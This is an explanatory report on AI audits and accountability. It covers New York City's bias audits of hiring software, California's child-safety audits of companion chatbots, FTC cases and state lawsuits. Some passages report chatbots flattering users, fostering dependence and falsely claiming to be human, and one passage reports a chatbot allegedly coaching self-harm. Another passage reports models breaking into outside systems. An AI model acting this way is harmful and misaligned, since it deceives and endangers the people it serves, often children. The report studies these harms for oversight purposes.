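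An employer that accepts the law applies to it must find an auditor. The rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. But the employer can choose a different auditor the next year, so auditors still have a reason to avoid offending their clients. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had early audits done by another of their own departments, which they called independent.

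One interviewee said their firm cared about job candidates but didn't see it as the firm's job to satisfy both the candidates' needs and the client's.

The employer or the vendor also supplies the data. One auditor said the city's guidance on selecting data was so loose that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Other auditors struggled to get data from vendors, who worried about trade secrets. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half the population is.

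The rules let employers pool their data, which makes sense for a small employer with too few applicants to analyse but can hide a bad result. Suppose the software selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at the bank, and the bank's data is pooled with data from other employers, where the same software selected 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women. The women's ratio in the combined data is 0.93, and the bank may rely on that audit even though its own ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers that seemed to be based on the same results, and often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report.

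An auditor may use test data when there isn't enough real data. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected were based on test data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and random scores will show little bias no matter how biased the software is.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose another 50 people of unknown sex applied to the call centre. If they were all women, the women's impact ratio would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 if the software rejected them all, or rise to 1.07 if it selected them all.

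Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary figures. In the worst case, where every unknown applicant belonged to the same group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could have been below 0.8.

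The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. This avoids publishing figures that depend on two or three people, but applicants from the omitted groups learn nothing from the audit.

### After a bad result

If the bank's audit finds a ratio of 0.6 for women, the bank can fix the software or stop using it. It can also give the score less weight, so that the law no longer applies, or it can break the law by not publishing the report.

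The last option, hiding the report, may be the cheapest. Publishing the ratio gives evidence to any rejected woman who wants to sue, and the law doesn't protect employers from such lawsuits. Suppose publication raises the bank's chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by 10 percentage points, an expected cost of $200,000. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Even if any fine were the maximum, hiding the report would save the bank money on average unless the chance of being fined exceeded about 37%.

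Some employers seem to hide their reports. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors they interviewed had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the study began. It didn't reply to the researchers, who note that it may have stopped using the software in New York.

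Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Yet 53% of these audits include at least one ratio below 0.8. This differs from the earlier count partly because one audit contains many ratios. Many auditors therefore reported unflattering figures about the software their clients used, and many clients published them. Withheld audits probably make the public record look better than the truth, but nobody knows by how much.

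Employers also seem to comply less over time. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier figures, and the city keeps no public archive.

### Enforcement by the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. On its page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report employers that used such software without an audit. But an applicant who received no notice usually doesn't know that software rejected her.

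In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's head, told the City Council that the department hadn't received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources for the work, and it was taking an "education-first approach".

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells audits under the law, so it gains from stricter enforcement.) RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance and the state's auditors found 17 potential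 cases. N'dure adds that the auditors had trouble with 75% of their test calls to 311, the city's information line, about hiring software.

The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). He said in an announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore among the least likely to get caught.

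The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and its approach has since changed. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) says Levine's strategy stresses enforcing existing laws.

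The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. But the city doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 yet. Until it does, employers have little reason to revise their estimate of the risk.

### What the law achieved

Before the law, the public had very few figures on how commercial hiring software treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have combined the published results into an open dataset. Vendors posted five of the first 19 reports that Groves and colleagues found. The law doesn't require vendors to publish audits, but presumably their customers ask for them.

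Some auditors said the law had prompted clients to keep better records and to discuss how they used AI. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because human recruiters might be more biased and nobody has to publish impact ratios for them.

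### How much the payment explains

If the city had assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, the published audits might have been better, since an auditor with no client to please has less reason to accept invented data. But if the rest of the law had stayed the same, the auditors would still have depended on employers and vendors for data, and would still have used the median. The 23 employers that considered themselves exempt would still have published nothing, and the department would have been no better at finding those that were wrong.

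The law could have let employers keep choosing and paying their auditors, but covered any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives it. It could also have required employers to file every audit with the city before using the software. These two changes would probably have produced far more audits than changing who pays, provided the city checked who had filed. Wright and colleagues recommend the wider definition and a common archive, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend registration before use.

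The narrow definition and weak enforcement therefore explain most of the missing audits. The risk of lawsuits explains some of the rest, and the auditor's fee explains very little. The fee may matter more for the quality of the audits that exist, but no one has repeated a random sample of them with independent data, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Without such repeat audits, there is no good way to separate the effect of the fee from the effects of bad data and a poorly chosen measure.

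This mostly rules out the auditor's fee as the problem, but not the employer's control over the audit. The employer decides whether the law applies, supplies much of the data and can keep the report out of public view. If the interviewees are right that vendors and employers lobbied for the narrow definition, it was not simply a drafting mistake.

Even if the audit were perfect, the call-centre applicant would learn that women's impact ratio was 0.6 but couldn't insist that a person read her application, and the bank wouldn't have to change anything. Illinois addresses discrimination more directly. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), since January its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions.

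## California's child-safety audits of companion chatbots

California will soon require audits that come closer to examining conduct than New York's do. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 1119, which requires companies to hire outside auditors to assess how their companion chatbots protect children. Its short title is Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

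State law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, the definition excludes bots that serve only for customer service. The law therefore doesn't cover the bank's chatbot or help the customer who is behind on her car loan. But if she had a 14-year-old daughter who talked to a companion chatbot every evening, the law would protect the daughter.

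### How audits left one bill and came back in another

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Early versions also required an outside audit. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, told legislators in a letter that the audit was removed from the bill after the industry had shown how burdensome it would be and how much proprietary information it might expose. *SB 1119* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, reprints the letter.

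In the same year, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would effectively ban minors from using chatbots. The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure that included audits. Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and to how its sponsors had put it forward. One of them, Children Now, wrote that it "contained numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold, and legislators built SB 1119 on its framework.

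The audit requirement comes partly from a text that a leading developer helped propose. That is a reason to read the clauses closely, though several committees rewrote them before they became law.

### What the chatbot must not do

From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards them. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), these include:

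- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- encouraging her to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
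- discouraging her from taking a health or safety worry to a suitable adult
- encouraging her to hide her use of the chatbot

The rest concern self-harm, alcohol and drugs, disordered eating, violence, sexual material, medical diagnosis, advertising, and the chatbot's claims to understand the child because of a special relationship with her. The operator also needs a crisis protocol. If it concludes that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent with a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis line. By default, the daughter could chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent could change those limits.

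At least for children, Adam's Law covers three things missing from AIUC-1: flattery, pressure to buy and recognising a user's distress. It shows that a legislature can require an audit to cover how a chatbot behaves, although some of the law's wording will be hard to apply.

The clause on flattery changed a good deal before it was enacted. Drafts from earlier in the year called a response "sycophantic" if it validated the user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of keeping her engaged, and excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to substantially impair her autonomy. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct. The enacted wording is easier to test, because two people can read a transcript and judge whether the praise fits the occasion without working out why the chatbot gave it. It is also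 narrower, because a chatbot can endorse a bad decision without praising the user, for example by telling a girl who has decided to stop seeing her friends that this makes sense.

### When an audit is due

An operator must have its first audit done by 1 January 2029 or before it first releases the chatbot, whichever is later. A chatbot that launches in 2030 needs an audit before any child uses it, while one already on the market can run for 18 months under the new conduct rules before an auditor's report is due. After the first audit, the operator needs another every two years. It also needs one before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows that the change would increase the danger to children, so an operator that underestimates the risk could avoid the extra audit.

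Operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt from the audits until 2032, but they must still follow the conduct rules. The exemption spares start-ups an expensive audit, but it may also cover most of the companies that specialise in companion chatbots. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 100 active companion apps worldwide, and few of them are likely to earn that much. Until 2032 the audits will therefore fall mainly on large companies with general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thinks such chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, can count as companions. If a court disagreed, there might be hardly any audits for the first three years.

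An operator that bans children doesn't need an audit either. It must determine users' ages and publish a general description of its method, but no auditor has to check how many children still get access.

### Reviewing the operator's documents

The operator arranges the audit. The auditor has a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the operator may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on the operator's premises. The auditor's report must describe the operator's policies, its measures against each risk, any material departures from the law and the strength of its internal controls.

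The law doesn't require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. The report must include documentation of tests of whether the safeguards work, but the operator can have run those tests itself. A conscientious auditor would probably ask to run new ones, since the report must describe whether the operator "adhered to" its policies as well as whether it wrote them. The operator could refuse, because the auditor has a right of access only to documentation.

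Suppose that in 1% of conversations where a child mentions going to bed, the chatbot urges her to stay. If the operator tests 50 such conversations, it has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. Its records would then accurately show no failures, and an auditor who only read them could at most report that 50 conversations were too few. An auditor with access to the chatbot could run 1,000 more and would almost certainly find the fault.

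The law has stricter requirements for testing whether users can find and use a chatbot's safety features than for testing whether the chatbot flatters them. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test those features on representative samples of children and parents.

### Who reads the report

The auditor gives the report to the operator. Within 30 business days, the operator must send the state's attorney general a summary, and one of the operator's officers must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the operator must post a "high-level summary" on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", a term the law doesn't define, and the operator may first redact trade secrets and private information about individuals.

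California's disclosure rule is weaker than the Illinois rule for frontier developers, which requires them to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's own report. In California, the operator writes everything the public sees. If the auditor found that the safeguards fail in long conversations, the operator might describe this in the summary as an opportunity to strengthen the monitoring of extended sessions, and the attorney general's staff might see no reason to ask for more.

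Two provisions make this less likely. The summary to the attorney general must include any material noncompliance the auditor found. By 2028, the attorney general must also set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots, so cause could come from parents instead of the operator's own account.

Earlier drafts would have given outsiders much more, as the committees' analyses show.

| | Drafts of April and June 2026 | Enacted law |
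|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years, and before some riskier updates |
| Rules for auditors | The attorney general would write them | Mostly in a separate law, AB 1405 |
| Full report | Goes to the attorney general automatically | Goes to the attorney general on request, for cause |
| Researchers | Could study anonymised, combined audit data | No access |
| Public information | A yearly state report that summarises every audit and common failings | A high-level summary by each operator |
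| Operator's risk assessment | Every year, considering data from actual use | Before launch or a substantial change |

Cost may explain some of the cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected "major costs annually" for the attorney general's public report. TechNet had also objected to handing reports to the state, even in confidence.

There are good reasons to keep full reports from the public. A report might describe which wording gets past a self-harm filter or quote a child's private conversations. Operators may also be more open with an auditor if the report won't be published. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) defended secrecy by saying that reports would contain the auditors' proprietary information, while the enacted law refers to protecting the audited companies.

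But these arguments don't explain why the attorney general needs cause to see a report. Under the drafts, reports stayed out of public records but every one went to the attorney general, who could have compared operators and noticed if one auditor's reports were always favourable. In Gujarat, accurate audits were worth buying partly because the regulator read them and knew which auditors were good, whereas California's attorney general will mostly read what the operators write.

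### The child's right to sue

If a child suffers actual harm because the operator broke the conduct rules, she or a parent can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Earlier drafts would also have allowed punitive damages.

This right doesn't let the family sue an operator for skipping an audit or hiring a careless auditor, and the law gives them no right to see the report or challenge its findings. They might still get the report during a lawsuit, though the law doesn't settle this. The confidentiality clause covers reports that operators submit to the attorney general, but operators must also keep an unredacted copy for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards, and a judge might order them to hand over that copy.

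An operator that learns a child died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with its chatbot must also preserve the relevant ones for at least three years and, where practicable, notify a parent. This provision may matter more than the audit to a family in court, because the conversations are evidence about their child, whereas an audit report mainly describes the operator's policies.

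Public prosecutors can enforce the whole law, including the audit requirement. The maximum penalty is $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent failure that affected 20,000 children could cost up to $100 million, compared with the Illinois maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation. The size of these penalties gives an operator a strong reason to want to know about faults, and perhaps to prefer an auditor who finds them early, but also a reason not to want them put in writing.

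### Two versions of the audit section

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, only one of which can apply. The first applies if a companion bill, AB 1405, does not take effect by 1 January 2027. It requires the auditor to be external and free of the operator's influence. Neither the auditor nor the operator may have a financial interest in the other, and the operator may not tie any payment to the results. The audit report must list the auditor's conflicts of interest and methods, and the lead auditor must sign it under penalty of perjury.

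The second version, which applies if AB 1405 takes effect by that date, contains none of these rules. It still requires an "independent third-party auditor" but leaves the definition of independence to AB 1405.

The second version should apply. Newsom approved AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) postpones some of its duties but sets no later date for the act as a whole, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them. Readers of SB 1119's official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), could easily miss this because the digest mentions the signature under penalty of perjury as if it were certain to apply.

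### AB 1405's rules for auditors

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

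A registered auditor must turn down an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. It may not assess its own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a position of responsibility at the audited company in the area under audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit. An earlier version also banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. Under the enacted text, they could join the company within weeks of finishing, as long as job talks began after the audit ended.

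"Reasonable compensation" from the audited company does not count as a conflict of interest. AB 1405 also lacks the express ban on results-based pay for auditors that appears in the unused version of SB 1119. A fee that depended on a clean report would probably still break the general rule on conflicts, and the agency can add further standards.

The most useful requirement may be that the report disclose its limits, including any gaps in the systems or evidence available to the auditor. For example, an auditor who was never able to test the chatbot would have to say so. But SB 1119 doesn't require the operator's summary to include those limits, so the attorney general might not learn of them without requesting the full report.

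AB 1405 forbids audit firms from silencing or punishing employees who report the firm's violations of AB 1405 to the attorney general, the state's Labor Commissioner or the agency. Such reports could expose a firm that copies last year's findings into this year's report. The rule doesn't cover other disclosures, so an employee who discovers that a chatbot is harming children gets no protection from it for telling the public.

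Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had argued that assurance about AI already falls within accountants' work. The profession's standards on independence are well developed, but an accountancy licence is little evidence that someone can tell whether a chatbot is fostering dependence in a 14-year-old.

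AB 1405's conflict rules may also not cover the first round of audits, because they bind only registered auditors. Operators must complete their first audits by 1 January 2029, which is also the agency's deadline for opening the register. Many of those audits will presumably take place in 2028, before there are any registered auditors, unless the register opens early. SB 1119's own rules would have covered that round, but they will no longer apply because AB 1405 took effect. An operator could still insist on strict independence, and accountants would remain bound by their professional code.

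The threat of removal from the register raises *L*, the auditor's loss from being caught hiding a fault. The operator still picks the auditor and can pick another two years later, so *d*, the extra chance of losing the client by reporting a fault, is unlikely to change much. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated a sample of the audits. California has not provided for anyone to do this, so the chance of detection may stay low. The law does require registered auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so an investigator could at least check an old report after a tragedy.

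### SB 813's voluntary verifiers

Newsom signed a third bill, SB 813, on the same day as AB 1405. It lets the Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as independent verification organizations, the term the federal FRONTIER Act uses for its licensed verifiers. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". Unlike the federal bill, SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier.

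According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the results. Each year the verifier must report on its methods and any funding changes relevant to its independence.

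According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a June draft would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, including a higher tier for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. The enacted law drops the commission and requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must consult consumer groups "as appropriate", but the law doesn't guarantee them a place in the working groups.

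A company might voluntarily pay for an audit partly to prepare its defence against lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This use of an audit is fair if it tested the behaviour that caused the harm. If it tested something else, the plaintiff's lawyers would have to explain to a jury why a favourable report proves little.

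### The arguments over cost and overlapping rules

Supporters of SB 1119 argued that parents can't keep up with every new product and its settings. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, wrote that training tends to reward chatbots for agreeing with users, so a chatbot might agree with a teenager who feels worthless. The group wanted companies that profit from such products to be held accountable, partly through outside audits. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and territories had also urged developers to accept outside audits that regulators could review.

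The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called audits burdensome and ineffective, and warned that European rules had produced a continuous loop of auditing. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said qualified AI auditors were few and charged steep fees. The Business Software Alliance had made similar points about AB 1405, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*.

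The cost of the register could make the shortage worse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 firms registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. That might deter some small specialists, who may know the most about children and chatbots.

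Industry groups also feared conflicting standards. TechNet pointed out that SB 243 required reminders every three hours to take a break, while SB 1119 would require periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI. It added that an operator might need two crisis protocols for the same conversation. Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on AB 1405, a Chamber of Commerce representative called the register premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors.

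The enacted law addresses several of these complaints. It repeals SB 243's special rules for users the operator knows are minors, lets one audit cover several comparable chatbots, and accepts an audit done for another law if its scope is substantially similar. The two-year cycle also helps operators, although Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted a stronger bill, had suggested it too. SB 243's crisis protocol remains in force alongside the new one for children, so some duplication remains.

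The complaint about missing standards is harder to answer. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Such standards exist for access controls, but each auditor may have to decide what counts as disproportionate flattery of a 14-year-old, and the operator can choose among auditors who decide differently.

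## What consumer protection law gives the user

Under California's new laws, the operator of a companion chatbot still hires the auditor. Consumer protection law instead gives businesses duties to their customers. The bank must not mislead the woman who is behind on her car loan, whether or not anyone has audited its chatbot. If the bank breaks the law, a public authority can act against it, and in many cases she can sue. Neither needs an auditor's finding to do so, and the case can continue even if the chatbot has a favourable certificate.

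In the United States, the FTC enforces a general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, but Congress exempted banks, so here the FTC could pursue the vendor but not the bank. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau covers large banks, and state attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer laws. Individuals can't sue under the FTC's statute, but most states' laws let them sue. The bank can't count on blaming the vendor, because a company may be liable for what its chatbot tells consumers even if another company developed it, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild in *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025).

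### Deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives consumers if its statements, omissions or practices are likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably about something material, meaning something that would probably affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as elderly people, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

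Some chatbot conduct easily meets this test. *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, by US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), describes a man whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. His AI companion repeatedly assured him it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

The debtor's case is less blatant. If the chatbot describes an extension accurately but doesn't mention the extra $300 in interest, the omission is likely to mislead her about the cost, so it could well be deceptive. The chatbot's failure to mention the hardship programme is harder to challenge, because a company has no general duty to describe all its products. But if she asked what her options were and the chatbot listed only the extension and immediate payment, the list would be misleading.

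A practice is **unfair** if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial. The $300 that each of the four million borrowers lost would qualify, although the $1.2 billion total falls outside Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk. The borrowers couldn't avoid a cost they didn't know about, and hiding it benefits only the lender.

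Flattery would be harder to challenge as unfair, because many people enjoy a warm chatbot and a judge might think an adult can discount its praise.

A certificate can itself be deceptive. If the bank displayed "independently certified" beside the chat window because it had a SOC 2 report, which doesn't assess the advice, customers might reasonably think that somebody had checked the advice. The FTC's case against TRUSTe shows that the agency will pursue false claims about assurance as it would other false advertising.

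### The Workado case

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado said it had trained the model on a wide range of material, including blog posts.

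Independent tests found that the AI detection tool was right about 53% of the time on general-purpose text, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. A customer who checked 100 blog posts would have expected about two mistakes but gotten about 47.

The FTC published its complaint and a proposed settlement in April 2025, then invited public comments for 30 days. The FTC says it received two comments. It approved the final order on 28 August, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order forbids Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such a tool unless it already has reliable evidence for the claim. Workado must keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The FTC drafted the email, which includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn’t have proof to back up those claims," according to CyberScoop.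 Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

The order imposed no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main shortcut for winning refunds in court. But if Workado breaks the order, each violation could cost it more than $50,000.

The scope of the investigation came from what customers had read. In a SOC 2 examination, by contrast, the vendor's commitments set much of the standard, and the vendor can write them with the auditor in mind. Workado had written its 98% claim to win customers, so it couldn't narrow the claim later without losing its benefit. But the case was easy partly because Workado had published a number. If a bank promises only a "helpful assistant", the FTC's counterparts have much less to test and would have to argue misleading omissions or unfairness instead.

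### Federal inquiries into chatbots

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots, especially their effects on children. Among other things, it asked how the companies make money from users' engagement. According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, they must also supply monthly figures on how often and how long people chat, by age group. The FTC can compel companies to produce such records, which an invited evaluator like METR can only request.

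Miller and Swift (2026) reported in June, in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, that the FTC's study was still forthcoming. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that it had chosen only a few companies so that it could publish the report before the industry changed beyond recognition. By then, at least seven states had passed their own restrictions on how chatbots deal with minors.

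The FTC has since opened a wider investigation that could lead to penalties. It began in the summer of 2026 and covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

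The investigation grew out of incidents in which models broke into outside systems, so it may produce little about flattery or pressure. The request for marketing material is more promising for users because it lets the FTC compare what the companies advertised with what they knew. The FTC also plans to question METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which cites CBS. If METR has findings that a developer kept out of a published report, the FTC could obtain them without the developer's approval.

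### What 42 attorneys general asked for

On 9 December 2025, state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies, warning that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" from their chatbots might break existing state laws. They defined sycophantic outputs as replies that seek the user's approval, for instance by flattering her or urging her to act on impulse. They defined delusional outputs as replies that are false or likely to mislead, which closely follows the legal test for deception. The letter also linked chatbots to several deaths.

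They made 16 requests and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. One request was for companies to allow outside scrutiny, including:

- independent audits that state and federal regulators can review
- regular assessments of child safety, which the company shares with auditors and regulators
- freedom for academics and civil society groups to test models before release without retaliation, and to publish "without prior approval from the company"

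The freedom to publish would have removed the developer's veto over METR's report on GPT-5. But it doesn't expressly extend to the auditors in the first item, and the attorneys general didn't specify who should choose or pay them. In a list of proposals published a month earlier, Georgetown Law (2025) had gone further and preferred that government agencies conduct the audits.

Some of the other requests would do more for an individual user than an audit. The companies were asked to promptly notify anyone who had received a potentially harmful reply of this kind, publish statistics on complaints, and keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue. If the bank followed the first request, it would tell the debtor about the $300 itself.

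Attorneys general from both parties signed the letter. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists signatories from Alabama to New York, but California and Texas did not sign. The letter had no legal force beyond its warning of lawsuits. According to AI CERTs, OpenAI and Perplexity acknowledged receiving it, while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment. That account predates the deadline, and the companies don't appear to have published their full replies since. There is no evidence that any of them accepted the publication clause.

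### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Eight states then sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia had signed the letter, and Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska joined them in suing. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and works with outside experts who review its policies and the model's behaviour.

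That response may not help much in court, because the states are accusing OpenAI of misleading people about safety. In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the states' theories. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety and human oversight, and that it hid its use of flattery and humanlike behaviour to make users dependent. It also alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by releasing an addictive product without adequate testing. AIUC-1 doesn't mention flattery, which is part of Arizona's deception claim.

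The states want financial penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could halt some advanced testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Florida filed a similar suit in June. The states' claims are still allegations, but states have won large sums on similar claims. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children on its social networks.

In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion platforms have since settled five wrongful-death cases. Settlements compensate families, but they end cases without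 a court deciding whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

OpenAI faces a growing number of such cases. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide before he began using it. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to stop taking the medicine that was keeping her alive. No American court appears to have issued a final judgment yet on whether a chatbot caused a death.

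A user who wins in court can collect damages only if the company has the money to pay them. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). It planned to auction its platform on 1 December, along with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale because it had no safeguards for the people whose chats would be sold, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

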